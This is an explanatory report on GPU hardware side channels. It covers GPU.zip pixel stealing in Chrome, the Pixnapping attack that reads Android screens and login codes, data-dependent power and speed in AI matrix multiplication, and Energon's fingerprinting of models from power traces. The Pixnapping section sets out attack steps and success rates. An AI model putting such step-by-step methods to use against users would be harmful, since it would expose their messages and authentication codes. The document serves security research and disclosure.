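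3. It draws pages on the GPU.

Chrome met all three in 2023. Firefox and Safari did not, so the researchers considered them safe from this attack.

The target site also has to allow framing. According to the researchers, most sites that show sensitive information refuse it. O'Connell and colleagues found that most sites don't block framing, which is consistent with this because most sites have nothing private to show. Banks and email services are therefore poor targets, but a site like Wikipedia, which reveals who the visitor is, remains a realistic one.

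In their answers to common questions, Wang and colleagues largely accept the objection. They tell ordinary users that they probably needn't worry under most circumstances, and tell website owners to block other sites from embedding their pages. Their disagreement is about what the attack implies for hardware. Code that follows every rule of constant-time programming can still leak data through an optimisation that it cannot detect or switch off. Patents also suggest that GPU makers are considering compression for more kinds of graphical data.

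### Responses in 2023

In March 2023, the researchers sent their findings to AMD, Apple, Arm, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and reported the Chrome attack to Google. The GPU makers largely declined to act. One replied that the side channel was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to prevent. Another said that software should deal with it. When the work became public in September, no GPU maker had committed to a patch, and Google was still deciding whether to change Chrome.

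In a statement added to SecurityWeek's *New GPU Side-Channel Attack Allows Malicious Websites to Steal Data*, Intel said it had not seen the full paper but had concluded that "the root cause is not in our GPUs but in third party software". This is partly right, since Chrome could stop the attack by preventing pages from filtering other sites' content. But the difference in memory traffic comes from Intel's hardware.

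### The position in 2026

Google had planned to phase out third-party cookies in Chrome, which would have removed the first of the three conditions. It abandoned the plan in 2024 and left the cookies on by default. In a later statement quoted in Thurrott's *It's Official*, Google vice president Anthony Chavez confirmed that Chrome would keep its "current approach to offering users third-party cookie choice". In June 2026, Chrome's restrictions on these cookies were still largely opt-in, whereas Firefox, Safari and Brave applied theirs by default.

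The second condition, that pages can apply filters to iframes, held at least until 2025, when lyra.horse's *SVG clickjacking* described pages applying chains of filters to them. The third, that the browser draws pages on the GPU, is unlikely to change because it makes the browser faster.

In October, InfoQ (2025) wrote that browsers had radically reduced pixel stealing by restricting iframes and cross-site cookies. This is more accurate for Firefox and Safari than for Chrome, whose default cookie settings don't provide this protection. Sites that refuse to be loaded in an iframe do protect their users in Chrome.

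InfoQ also reported that the affected GPU makers had never patched GPU.zip. AMD's index of security notices, *Security is a Priority*, lists a brief from February 2026 called "AMD GPU Timing-Based Side Channels". The title could describe GPU.zip or several other attacks, and AMD notes that a brief doesn't necessarily mean its products are affected.

### Ways to close the leak

Browser makers can stop the Chrome attack by withholding cookies from sites embedded in iframes or by blocking filters on those sites. The same changes would stop Hot Pixels. The hardware would still leak information to any program that found another way to make the GPU process private images. *EXAM* describes an attack on Macs in which a program monitors the shared cache while the GPU draws the screen, without using website filters. Each measurement covers 57 of the screen's 1,600 rows of pixels, so the attack is much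 coarser than reading single pixels, but changing a browser's iframe rules would not prevent it.

Turning off compression everywhere would remove the source of the leak. Wang and colleagues think this is probably unworkable, because screens with more pixels and higher frame rates need ever more memory bandwidth. Keeping the algorithms secret has already failed, since the team worked out several of them with what they call modest effort.

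A GPU could instead compress every block to the same size. Imagination, a British GPU designer, has proposed a scheme that uses lossy compression when lossless compression can't reach that size. Memory traffic would no longer depend on the image, and the designers expect the loss to be invisible, but small errors could build up over repeated passes. The data would also still affect power consumption, so attacks like Hertzbleed would remain possible.

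Using the tile-X memory layout on Intel chips avoids compression only as long as Intel doesn't start compressing data in that layout. In November 2023, Yingchen Wang's *Publications* mentioned a patch in progress for Mesa. Once finished, the patch would protect only programs that draw through Mesa, so it wouldn't help most Windows and Mac users.

Wang and colleagues prefer a new contract between hardware and software. A program would mark a buffer as sensitive, and the GPU would be guaranteed not to apply data-dependent compression to it. A future design could use the GPU's existing metadata table to exempt blocks. The GPU's maker would not have to reveal its compression algorithm, and unmarked data would keep the full benefit of compression. The contract could later cover other data-dependent optimisations.

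In Chrome, the browser would have to mark the framed page and every layer that a filter produces from it. If it missed one, the attacker could measure that layer instead. The researchers suggest borrowing methods from information-flow research for tracking how secret data spreads through a program. Marking layers would mainly affect pages that apply filters to other sites' content, so it would be much less disruptive than turning off compression for everything.

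Part of such a contract exists in Vulkan, a widely used programming interface for GPUs. An extension called VK_EXT_image_compression_control lets a program ask for a particular image to be stored uncompressed. It works only where the GPU's driver supports it, and it covers only compression, not other data-dependent optimisations. A browser would also have to use it for every sensitive layer.

AMD has shown that a GPU maker can add a security mode after selling the hardware. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes a mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears the GPU's registers between processes. AMD created it for a different leak, in which one program could read pixel data that another had left behind, and customers have to switch it on. The mode probably wouldn't stop GPU.zip, because Chrome's GPU process handles both the attacker's filters and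 the victim's pixels, and clearing registers doesn't change how well an image compresses.

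## Pixnapping: the same leak between Android apps

GPU.zip could only steal pixels from websites that Chrome would show in a frame. Two years later, several of the same researchers, including Yingchen Wang, who led the work on GPU.zip, moved the attack to Android, where one app can place its windows on top of another's. *Pixnapping* (Alan Wang, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an app with no special permissions can read what other apps display, including login codes that exist only on the phone.

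### Opening one app and covering it with another

An Android app can't read another app's memory or private files, and it needs the user's consent to record the screen. But apps can open one another, as when a link in a message opens a map. To do this, an app sends an intent, which is a request for Android to start a particular activity (roughly one screen of an app).

When an app opens another app's activity, Android brings the new activity to the front and moves the first app to the background. The first app can still send intents from there, so it can open its own activities, which may be partly transparent, in front of the app it launched. Android requires a special permission for windows that float above other apps, but not for activities stacked in this way.

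A system program called SurfaceFlinger combines the visible windows into one image. When an app requests it, SurfaceFlinger also blurs whatever is behind a window, for example to make a menu look like frosted glass. The app can request the blur but never receives the blurred image, much as a web page can apply an SVG filter to a frame that it can't read.

Pixnapping builds the old recipe for pixel stealing out of these parts:

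1. The malicious app opens the target app at the screen that shows the secret.
2. It opens a masking activity in front, which is opaque except for one transparent point over the pixel it wants.
3. It opens another activity that uses blur to enlarge this pixel.
4. An encoding activity prepares the enlarged pixel so that its colour will affect the time needed to draw the layers above.
5. A stack of semi-transparent activities blurs the result again and again. The researchers call these "transmitting activities".
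6. The app measures how long the frames take, decides which colour the pixel was, and moves on to the next one.

To enlarge a single pixel, Wang and colleagues exploited a quirk in SurfaceFlinger, whose blur can stretch a small region across a larger area. The stretched pixel gives the GPU enough identical data to produce a measurable delay. An ordinary blur would dilute the pixel instead, because it replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. A single dark pixel averaged over a 100 by 100 square would contribute only one part in ten thousand.

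The app measures time with the display's refresh signal, which prompts apps to prepare the next frame. The browser attacks use requestAnimationFrame for the same purpose.

The attack can run without the user seeing it. The researchers' code includes an activity that hides the other activities, and they describe their attack on login codes as stealthy.

### Why browser defences no longer help

In Chrome, GPU.zip depended on the browser allowing cookies in frames and filters on frames, and on the target site allowing itself to be framed. Pixnapping needs none of these. To attack a website, the malicious app opens it in a Chrome custom tab, a browser page that other apps can launch and that shares Chrome's cookies. The site loads as the main page, with the user logged in.

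X-Frame-Options can't block the attack because there is no frame, and restrictions on third-party cookies don't apply to a page the browser opens directly. Changing Chrome's filter rules wouldn't help either, since SurfaceFlinger blurs the page after Chrome has drawn it. The attack can therefore reach Gmail and Google's account pages, which don't load in other sites' frames.

Pixnapping can also reach information that never appears on a website. The Google Authenticator app generates short codes on the phone for two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Google Maps also keeps its Timeline, a record of the places someone has been, on the phone. No earlier pixel-stealing attack could read the codes or the Timeline.

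Apps can tell Android to block screenshots and screen recordings of their windows, but this doesn't stop Pixnapping, which uses neither. Pixnapping can read only what an app displays, so if a banking app shows dots in place of a PIN, the attacker sees only dots. Authenticator calculates each code from a secret key that it doesn't normally show, so stealing one code doesn't let the attacker calculate the next.

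Pixnapping works outside the browser, but the victim has to install and open a malicious app, whereas GPU.zip only required a visit to a web page. Since version 11, Android has restricted apps from listing the other apps on a phone, but the Pixnapping team found that the malicious app can still check whether a target is installed by trying to open it. Google declined to fix this separate leak, according to The Hacker News' *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025).

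### What the researchers stole

Wang and colleagues tested Google's Pixel 6, 7, 8 and 9 and Samsung's Galaxy S25, using Android versions 13 to 16. Their published code contains attacks on these targets:

| Target | Opened in | What the attack reads |
|---|---|---|
| Google Account | Chrome | the user's name and home address |
| Gmail | Chrome | the email at the top of the inbox |
| Perplexity, an AI search service | Chrome | the most recent AI chat listed |
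| Google Maps | its own app | a Timeline entry for a chosen date |
| Google Messages | its own app | the latest text message from a chosen number |
| Signal, an encrypted messenger | its own app | the latest message from a chosen number |
| Venmo, a payment service | its own app | the account balance |
| Google Authenticator | its own app | the current login code |

Signal's encryption protects a message on its way to the phone, but the app has to decrypt the message to display it, so Pixnapping can read it from the screen. The attack on Perplexity likewise steals part of a conversation with an AI system by reading text on the user's screen. It reveals nothing about the computation that produced the answer.

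Particle.news' *Researchers Unveil 'Pixnapping' Android Attack That Steals On‑Screen Data in Seconds* puts Pixnapping's speed at roughly 0.6 to 2.1 pixels per second. That is at least three times as fast as GPU.zip in Chrome on the Pixel 6, which leaked 0.2 pixels per second with many errors. At Pixnapping's speed, stealing the usual test image, a 48-by-48-pixel checkerboard, would take between 18 minutes and a little over an hour.

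Phone screens have very small pixels, so even a short piece of text covers many of them. According to the researchers' instructions, the target email has to stay at the top of the inbox for 10 to 25 hours while the attack copies it. If the fastest phone took 10 hours and the slowest took 25, the copied area contained between 54,000 and 76,000 pixels, equivalent to a strip 100 pixels high and 540 to 760 wide. A new email during that time would push the target out of position.

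The instructions also warn against touching the phone during an attack, because disturbances cause errors, and recommend setting a long screen timeout. The code looks for each secret at fixed screen coordinates. The correct coordinates depend on the phone and the app's layout, and the code includes a tool for finding them by hand. An attacker might meet these conditions overnight on one known model of phone, but the longer attacks would be difficult against someone who picks up the phone every few minutes.

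### A login code in under 30 seconds

Authenticator's codes have six digits and change every 30 seconds. At 0.6 to 2.1 pixels per second, the attack could read only 18 to 63 pixels in that time, far too few to copy one digit, so Wang and colleagues used Stone's earlier method of reading a few well-chosen pixels per character.

Three black-or-white pixels have only eight possible combinations, too few to tell ten digits apart, so each digit takes four readings and the whole code takes 24.

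The team also had to make each reading faster. They took 16 timing measurements per pixel, down from 34 or 64 in the other attacks, and cut the pause between pixels from 1.5 seconds to 70 milliseconds. For 24 pixels, this reduced the total pause from 36 seconds, which is longer than the code lasts, to less than 2 seconds. The app also checked the phone's clock and waited for a new code to appear before starting, so it had the full 30 seconds to read it.

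The researchers tried to steal 100 codes on each Google phone. The last column of the table is calculated from their results, on the assumption that errors in the six digits are independent:

| Phone | Complete codes correct | Average time (seconds) | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 6 | 73% | 14.3 | 95% |
| Pixel 7 | 53% | 25.8 | 90% |
| Pixel 8 | 29% | 24.9 | 81% |
| Pixel 9 | 53% | 25.3 | 90% |

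The oldest phone leaked fastest and most reliably. On the Pixel 8, the attack got most digits right but fewer than a third of the codes, since one wrong digit makes the whole six-digit code wrong. An attacker can't correct mistakes by averaging several attempts, because each attempt reads a different code. Three independent attempts on the Pixel 8 would produce at least one correct code about 64 per cent of the time, though the attacker might have to submit wrong codes to find out which one was correct.

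The attack didn't work within 30 seconds on the Galaxy S25 because the measurements were too noisy. Wang and colleagues left the problem for later work.

A stolen code is only useful to someone who also has the victim's password and can log in almost immediately. Stealing a code takes 25 seconds on average, which leaves about 5 seconds before it changes, although many services accept a code for a short time afterward to allow for delays. Attackers often get passwords from data breaches or fake login pages, and two-factor authentication is meant to protect people when that happens. Authenticator also has an optional privacy screen that asks for a PIN or fingerprint, so that opening the app isn't enough to display the codes.

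### Compression on Google's phones, an open question on Samsung's

The delays could also have come from throttling, and GPU.zip had found only preliminary evidence of compression on the Pixel 6's Arm GPU. Wang and colleagues investigated the cause more closely on the Pixel 7, 8 and 9, which also have Arm GPUs.

The researchers varied the number of transmitting activities and measured how long each frame took to draw. They also used Arm's profiling software to count the GPU's reads from external memory during these tests, because throttling alone would not change that count. They monitored the phones' thermal state and ran further checks to rule out the effects behind Hertzbleed and Hot Pixels. They concluded that the colour-dependent timing came from compression.

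This evidence is strong, but less direct than the evidence for Intel's and AMD's GPUs, where the GPU.zip team read the compressed data and worked out the format. The counters in the Pixnapping experiment record only how much data the GPU reads, so they don't show how it encodes a block.

The team didn't run this experiment on the Galaxy S25. That phone has a Qualcomm GPU and Samsung's version of Android, and the researchers had to change the attack for it. The enlargement step uses a different kind of drawing surface, and the basic black-and-white test relies on Chrome. The S25 results show that the colour of a hidden pixel affects frame times. Compression is a plausible cause, since Qualcomm has publicly described it in its GPUs, but throttling or some feature of Samsung's software could also contribute.

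Turning off GPU compression for sensitive windows should remove the difference in memory traffic on the Google phones. No one can predict whether this would also protect the Samsung phone, because the cause there is still unknown.

### Two patches for the blur

Wang and colleagues reported Pixnapping to Google in February 2025, and Google published a fix in September under the identifier CVE-2025-48561. AhnLab's *Google Android Family September 2025 Routine Security Update Advisory* (2025) lists Pixnapping among the high-severity flaws that disclose information, but The Hacker News gives its CVSS severity score as 5.5 out of 10, which counts as medium.

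NIST's *CVE-2025-48561* (2025) links to the patch, which is in the part of Android that contains SurfaceFlinger. The patch limits how many activities an app can use blur on. According to The Hacker News, Google's note on the patch describes the problem as an app that requests "lots and lots of blurs".

Such a limit should do little harm to legitimate apps, which rarely need dozens of blurred layers and already have to work without blurs at times. Google's *Window blurs* tells developers to check whether the system has blurs enabled and to prepare a second design for when it doesn't.

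The researchers found a way around the limit before they made Pixnapping public in October, but kept the details secret while Google worked on another patch. According to The Hacker News, the workaround involves a change to the attack's timing. Google told the site that the September patch "partially mitigates this behavior" and promised a second patch in December. Google also said that an attacker would need specific data about the target device.

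The December fix is harder to confirm. Google's Android security bulletin for that month lists neither CVE-2025-48561 nor Pixnapping (Google, 2025). The second fix may have its own identifier. It could also have gone into the separate bulletin for Pixel phones, which covers flaws that other manufacturers don't have to fix to declare their phones up to date. In that case, an up-to-date phone from another manufacturer might not include it.

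By March 2026, Google had also announced the removal of seven fixes from the December bulletin. It called several of them incomplete but didn't connect any with Pixnapping. Particle.news describes the December update as a broader fix without explaining what the update restricts.

Public evidence therefore doesn't show whether the second patch works. There are no known reports of another bypass in 2026, but nobody has published a test of the original attack and the workaround on a fully updated phone. The researchers' code supports versions of Android up to a build from September 2025, and they have said they plan to release more versions.

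Even a complete fix reaches users unevenly. Google sends its changes to phone makers, which must adapt them to each model and distribute them. Phones that no longer receive updates keep the old version of SurfaceFlinger.

There is no sign that criminals have used Pixnapping. In October 2025, Google said it had seen no exploitation and had found no apps on Google Play that used the flaw. Kaspersky's *Pixnapping vulnerability* describes it as a research project that someone could build into real malware. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that attackers, possibly customers of a spyware company, may have exploited two of the flaws Google fixed in December, but neither is Pixnapping. The lack of known cases is reassuring but not conclusive, because an app that measures frame times leaves few traces.

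### The compression stays

Both patches targeted Android's software. The September patch changed how often an app can request blur, but the GPU still compresses smooth images better than noisy ones. In a February 2026 talk at Stanford on *Pixnapping*, Wang still described a hardware side channel that affects nearly all modern Android devices.

Limiting blur is a sensible fix because Pixnapping needs many repeated operations to make one pixel's effect measurable. But blur is only one way to get them, and the limit won't help if an attacker finds another effect that makes the GPU process a hidden pixel repeatedly. Similarly, the cache attack in *EXAM* still worked after Apple's earlier fixes.

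Android could instead let an app refuse to appear beneath another app's transparent windows, as an app counterpart to X-Frame-Options. Authenticator could use this setting for its codes and a messenger for its conversations, while apps with nothing private on screen could still allow the visual effects. The setting would protect against any attack that relies on such windows, whether the leak comes from compression or from clock speed. But like X-Frame-Options, it would only help where developers turned it on.

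## Matrix multiplication: data-dependent power and speed in AI computation

Hot Pixels and the Hertzbleed pixel attack relied on data that makes a chip draw more power and throttle. Nearly all the arithmetic in AI models is multiplication of matrices, which are large tables of numbers. In his talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations*, Meta engineer Horace He said that matrix multiplication made up 99.8 per cent of the arithmetic in one language model and 61 per cent of its running time.

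Several teams have measured whether the values in the matrices change a GPU's power use and speed. They wanted to save electricity, run fair benchmarks or audit AI developers. Their experiments did not test whether someone could work out a particular input from the power or speed.

### The same steps with different bit flips

To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, a GPU pairs every row of A with every column of B, multiplies each pair entry by entry and adds up the products. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications and almost as many additions, whatever numbers the matrices contain. As Horace He (2024) points out in *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!*, the order of the steps and the memory addresses don't depend on the values either. Ordinary matrix multiplication therefore follows the rules of constant-time code.

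The values do affect how many bits change inside the arithmetic units. Suppose one unit works through a row and a column of 16-bit numbers:

- If every entry is 0, the inputs, the products and the running total all stay the same, so almost nothing flips.
- If every entry in the row is 2 and every entry in the column is 0.5, the inputs and the product still don't change. Only the running total does, because the unit adds 1 at each step.
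- If the entries are random, about 8 of the 16 bits in each input flip at every step.

In a real GPU, many threads take turns on each unit, so the values don't arrive simply in row order. This makes the number of flips hard to calculate, so the researchers measured power instead.

### Random numbers draw more power than repeated ones

For *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) used Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs in the Perlmutter supercomputer. They multiplied two 16,384 by 16,384 matrices of 64-bit numbers 100 times in a row. In one version, every entry of the first matrix was 2.0 and every entry of the second was 0.5. In the other, every entry of both matrices was a random number between 0 and 1.

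The GPU drew about 239 watts on the fixed values and 398 on the random ones, which is 67 per cent more and close to its rated limit of 400 watts. It also ran about 4 per cent slower on the random values, at 18.6 trillion operations per second instead of 19.4. Differences between individual chips can't explain the increase in power, because power varied by less than 2 per cent across the three computers the team tested.

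The arrangement of the values affected power draw as much as the values did. The researchers filled half of each matrix with random numbers and half with zeros, then varied only the pattern. When the zeros formed large blocks, the GPU drew less power. When rows or columns of zeros alternated finely with rows or columns of random numbers, it drew as much power as for a matrix with no zeros.

Bhalachandra and colleagues then replaced the random half with a single repeated number. Power fell sharply when the zeros filled whole rows or columns, but stayed close to the rated limit when the zeros and that number alternated in a fine checkerboard. The researchers concluded that power depends less on the values than on how much they change from one row or column to the next.

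The same comparison on an AMD server processor produced a smaller difference. The processor drew 188 watts with random values and 158 watts with fixed ones, and the running time hardly changed. Both figures were well below its limit of 280 watts.

### Which properties of the data matter

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, tested more kinds of data while deliberately avoiding any effect on speed. They chose matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 because this was the largest power of two that didn't consistently make their 300-watt A100 throttle. For each kind of data, they averaged ten sets of random numbers and at least 10,000 multiplications per set. Power changed by up to 38 per cent:

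- Choosing all the entries from a small set of values reduced power.
- Starting from a single repeated value in each matrix, power rose as the team randomised more of the bits in every entry.
- Sorting the entries reduced power, and it fell further when the sorting lined up small values in A with small values in B.
- Setting more entries to zero also reduced power. In sorted matrices of floating-point numbers, however, adding zeros first increased it, with a peak at 30 to 40 per cent zeros.

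Bit flips would explain that last result, because scattering zeros through a sorted matrix puts unlike values next to each other. They may also explain why power fell when the team raised the average of the random numbers but not when they changed the spread. Numbers close to 1,000 share their sign and most of their leading bits, so fewer bits flip between them than between numbers scattered around zero.

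The trends were the same on Nvidia's V100 and H100, the data-centre generations before and after the A100, and weaker on a Quadro RTX 6000 workstation card. Across the experiments, power tended to be lower when the values contained fewer 1 bits or when the paired values had more bits in common, though there were exceptions. Gregersen and colleagues present bit flips as the explanation only as a hypothesis.

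Within each number format, running times agreed to about a microsecond. One multiplication of this size takes about 55 microseconds at the A100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, so the result rules out a speed difference of more than about 2 per cent for that format, but not a smaller one.

### Power as a measure of hidden computation

Data-dependent power makes it harder to use electricity consumption to check how much computation an AI developer has done. Some proposed international agreements on AI would limit the computing power used in training, and an inspector might enforce the limit with a tamper-proof electricity meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how well this would work if the developer tried to cheat.

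Measurements of energy per operation on an A100 covered every combination of five number formats, two ways of using memory and six kinds of data. With the format and memory use held fixed, the data that used the most energy typically needed 1.88 times as much as the data that used the least. The median clock speed was the same for every kind of data, so clock speed doesn't explain the difference. Number format changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, while memory use changed it by only 4 per cent.

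A second test used only 16-bit numbers and found that power varied by a factor of 1.83 depending on the data. Multiplying zeros drew the least power, followed by matrices containing only 0, 1, 2 and 3, then matrices with every other column set to zero. Two kinds of random numbers and a checkerboard that alternated between a bit pattern and its inverse drew the most, in roughly equal amounts.

The researchers designed the checkerboard to flip every input bit at every step, about twice as many as flip with random numbers. If input flips alone determined the energy, the checkerboard should have used clearly more than random numbers did. One reason it didn't may be that the GPU reached its power cap on the data that drew the most power, which lowers the measured maximum. The arithmetic units may also encode their inputs internally in a way that Nvidia hasn't disclosed. Bit flips explain the broad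 pattern, but nobody outside Nvidia can yet use them to predict the power for a given matrix.

### Faster multiplication on predictable data

Horace He noticed the effect on speed by accident in 2022, when one software library appeared to multiply matrices over 10 per cent faster than another. The faster library's own test had filled the matrices with whole numbers. When he ran both libraries on the same data, the advantage disappeared.

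He then compared how fast an A100 multiplied matrices containing different data, using matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers in a 16-bit format. The GPU performed 295 trillion operations per second with zeros and 257 trillion with normally distributed random numbers, so it was about 15 per cent faster with zeros. His published benchmark code, posted under the username Chillee, tests each kind of data ten times in shuffled order and takes the median, so a gradual change in temperature is unlikely to have caused the difference.

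To check that power was responsible, he changed the GPU's limits. Lowering the power limit from 330 watts widened the speed gap between zeros and random numbers, but the gap narrowed again at the minimum setting of 100 watts. He then set the power limit to 200 watts and lowered the maximum clock speed. The gap shrank, and it disappeared once the clock was so slow that neither kind of data pushed the GPU to its power limit. Taneja and colleagues used the same kind of control for Hot Pixels.

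In the power-limit test, the gap grew as the limit was lowered, which is also evidence against a compression effect like the one in GPU.zip. Compression would save time only if memory were the bottleneck. A lower power limit slows the arithmetic, so memory should become less of a bottleneck and any gap due to compression should shrink.

### When a power difference becomes a time difference

Kimpson and colleagues describe a GPU's power with a simple model:

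P = r · F + P₀

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the power the GPU uses for everything else, such as leakage and cooling. The data affects r. If the GPU has a maximum rate F_max and a power limit P_max, it can run at

F = min(F_max, (P_max − P₀) / r)

Hot Pixels calls a GPU frequency-constrained if it can run at F_max within its power limit. The data then changes only how much power the GPU draws. If r is too large for that, the GPU is power-constrained and the data changes its speed.

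The model helps explain why a 67 per cent increase in power slowed the GPU by only 4 per cent in the experiment by Bhalachandra and colleagues. With fixed values, the GPU drew about 160 watts less than its power limit, and nearly all the extra power for random values fitted within that margin. At the measured energy per operation, running the random values at the full 19.4 trillion operations per second would have taken about 415 watts, slightly above the limit. The team didn't report clock speeds, so throttling is an inference, but it fits the measurements well.

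Throttling also reduces the slowdown, because the voltage falls with the clock, which lowers r. In the 16-bit test by Kimpson and colleagues, the energy per operation differed by 83 per cent between the data that used the least energy and the data that used the most, but the clock fell by only 5 per cent, from 1,410 to 1,335 megahertz.

Heat also affects speed. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Meta reported that the training speed of its Llama 3 405B model varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock and voltage settings. A variation of that size could hide a small effect of the data when comparing measurements taken hours apart.

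### Larger differences in tests for Olmo-core

Speed differences on newer hardware can be larger, but their cause is less certain. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software for training mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them.

The team was comparing two ways of moving data between GPUs, and one of them seemed to make the multiplications faster. But one test had used random values for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), while the other had used whatever was in uninitialised memory. When both tests used the same kind of weights, the advantage disappeared.

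The researchers then reproduced the effect on a single Nvidia B300 GPU by changing only the weights. They timed one large multiplication and a grouped one, which handles eight experts in a single call:

| Weights | Grouped (ms) | Single (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normally distributed | 31.1 | 24.7 |
| Random, uniformly distributed | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| One magnitude, random signs | 26.0 | 24.2 |
| One repeated value | 20.6 | 24.4 |
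| Zeros | 18.9 | 19.4 |

Compared with normally distributed weights, zeros reduced the time by 39 per cent in the grouped multiplication and 21 per cent in the single one. A repeated value reduced it by 34 per cent in the grouped multiplication but barely reduced it in the single one. This suggests that repetition doesn't always save power, or that power doesn't always limit speed.

These figures come from one run, with the weights tested in a fixed order and five timed calls for each. Tao and colleagues didn't record the clock speed, power or temperature. They say their test didn't isolate the cause, but they consider throttling plausible. In a separate stress test, their B300s were at the power limit almost constantly, the median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz, and the multiplications slowed with it. But that test varied the size and shape of the matrices, not their values.

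The GPU may not have had time to reach its power limit, since even the slowest weights kept it busy for only about a fifth of a second. However, another experiment suggests that this can be long enough. *FinGraV* (2024) reports that the first few runs of a large multiplication, each lasting a few milliseconds at most, drew so much power that the GPU's firmware throttled it. That experiment used similar data-centre hardware, but not a B300.

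Compression is a less likely explanation. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can compress data in memory, but according to the company's documentation, a program has to request this for each block it reserves. The benchmark did not request it, and a later check on the same type of GPU found no sign of compression in ordinary memory. The integrated graphics chips in GPU.zip compressed data without any request from the program.

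### How often data-centre GPUs reach their limits

Large matrix multiplications often push modern data-centre GPUs to their power limit. Nvidia's advertised speed for the H100 assumes a clock of 1.83 gigahertz, but Horace He found that the GPU couldn't sustain that clock during large multiplications on random data. He concluded that power limits these multiplications more than arithmetic or memory does. A later result from Nvidia supports this conclusion. Nvidia gained speed in an industry training benchmark on 512 H100s by shifting power from the cache to the arithmetic units. *CompPow* (2026) also describes matrix multiplications as power-constrained, but it doesn't describe a common operation for exchanging data between GPUs that way.

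A model answering a user alternates between heavy and light loads. Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, recorded the power of an AMD MI300X, a 750-watt GPU, while it ran a language model called Qwen3-14B. The work has two phases:

- During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once. Power stayed close to the limit, and the average clock speed was lower.
- During decode, the GPU generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Power stayed below the limit.

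The values in a prompt are therefore more likely to affect speed during prefill. During decode they should mainly affect power, except during short peaks that sometimes exceed the limit. None of these studies measured how much time GPUs across a data centre spend at their limits, which will depend on the model, the cooling and how many requests each GPU processes at once.

Even at the limit, it is hard to infer the data in one multiplication from its speed. Power management on the MI300X adjusts the clock every one to a few milliseconds, but many steps in a language model take less than a millisecond, so the clock speed during a step depends partly on the steps before it. Jain and colleagues found that the same step ran at different speeds each time, even on the same GPU. An observer would have to separate the effect of the data from this variation.

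### Why the measurements don't identify an input

Most of the experiments compared extremes, such as a matrix of zeros and a matrix of random numbers. An AI model in use doesn't switch between such extremes. Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, on real text, but they varied the amount of work, not the text. None of the teams tested whether power use or speed differs between two ordinary prompts of the same length.

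Changing the prompt probably has a much smaller effect than the changes described above. In most of a language model's multiplications, one matrix contains the model's weights, which are the same for every user, and only the other depends on the prompt. Tao and colleagues changed only the weights. The other teams generally changed both matrices together, so their results also include the effect of changing the weights, which a prompt can't do.

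Multiplying very different matrices can also draw the same power. In the tests by Bhalachandra and colleagues, multiplying a matrix with half its entries set to zero drew as much power as multiplying one with no zeros, so an observer couldn't tell from the power how many entries were zero.

Kimpson and colleagues deliberately produced such a match. In an honest run, the GPU did a declared number of multiplications on data that took more energy to process, then sat idle for the rest of a ten-second period. In a dishonest run, it did the same number on data that took less energy and used the energy saved for hidden work. The two runs used almost the same total energy, although the hidden work equalled up to 41 per cent of what the GPU could have done in the full ten seconds at its rated speed. The comparison used only total energy, so an inspector who recorded power over time might have noticed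 a difference.

Some broad facts about the data may still be visible. In his talk, Horace He repeats a story from someone whose model suddenly seemed to train much faster. The training had failed, and the values had turned into "not a number", the code a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result. Because the values were all the same, few bits flipped and the GPU throttled less. An observer could have inferred from the speed that something had gone badly wrong with the data, but not what the data had been.

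## Energon, GATEBLEED and SparLeak: attacks on AI workloads

Unlike the teams that measured matrix multiplication, three teams have used hardware behaviour to attack AI models as they ran. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) read a GPU's power and temperature. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) timed a matrix unit in Intel's server processors as it woke from a power-saving state. *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tracked which parts of memory a language model read on a shared GPU. Only SparLeak recovered details of users' questions and the words of the answers.

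### Energon: identifying a model by its power use

The attacker in Energon shares a cloud GPU with other customers and reads its sensors with nvidia-smi, the monitoring tool that the Hot Pixels team used. The tool doesn't require administrator rights. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can divide some data-centre GPUs into partitions with separate processing units and memory. The sensors still measure the whole device, so each customer's readings include the effects of everyone else's work.

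The attack works because models of different sizes use power differently. Chaudhuri and colleagues first ran small translation models on a laptop GPU. These were transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, with an encoder that processes the original sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. In the smallest model, power rose to about 6 watts during encoding, then climbed in steps to 20 watts during decoding. Models with more layers drew more power, and their power rose in more steps.

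For the main tests, the team used an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. They recorded 100 traces of power and temperature for each model, each lasting 120 seconds with about seven readings per second. A small neural network learned from 80 per cent of the traces and classified the rest. Its tasks included counting a model's attention heads, the parallel units that relate each word to the others:

| What the network had to identify | Average accuracy |
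|---|---|
| Family of a language model (eight models in four families) | 89% |
| Family of an image model (eight models in four families) | 85% |
| Number of attention heads, within Google's T5 family | 100% |
| Number of layers, within Meta's translation models | 100% |

Accuracy for the language-model families was still about 89 per cent when another program was multiplying matrices on the same GPU.

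Energon recovers a model's design but nothing about its inputs. Its network could output only a model family or a number of layers or heads, and the researchers didn't compare traces from different inputs. The network was also limited to the models it was trained on, so it would match an unfamiliar model to the most similar one in that set.

A model's design is still useful to an attacker. Chaudhuri and colleagues built substitutes for two of Google's image models from the details they had recovered, then altered images until the substitutes misclassified them. The original models also misclassified the altered images in 83 to 99 per cent of attempts.

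### Nvidia's advice on telemetry

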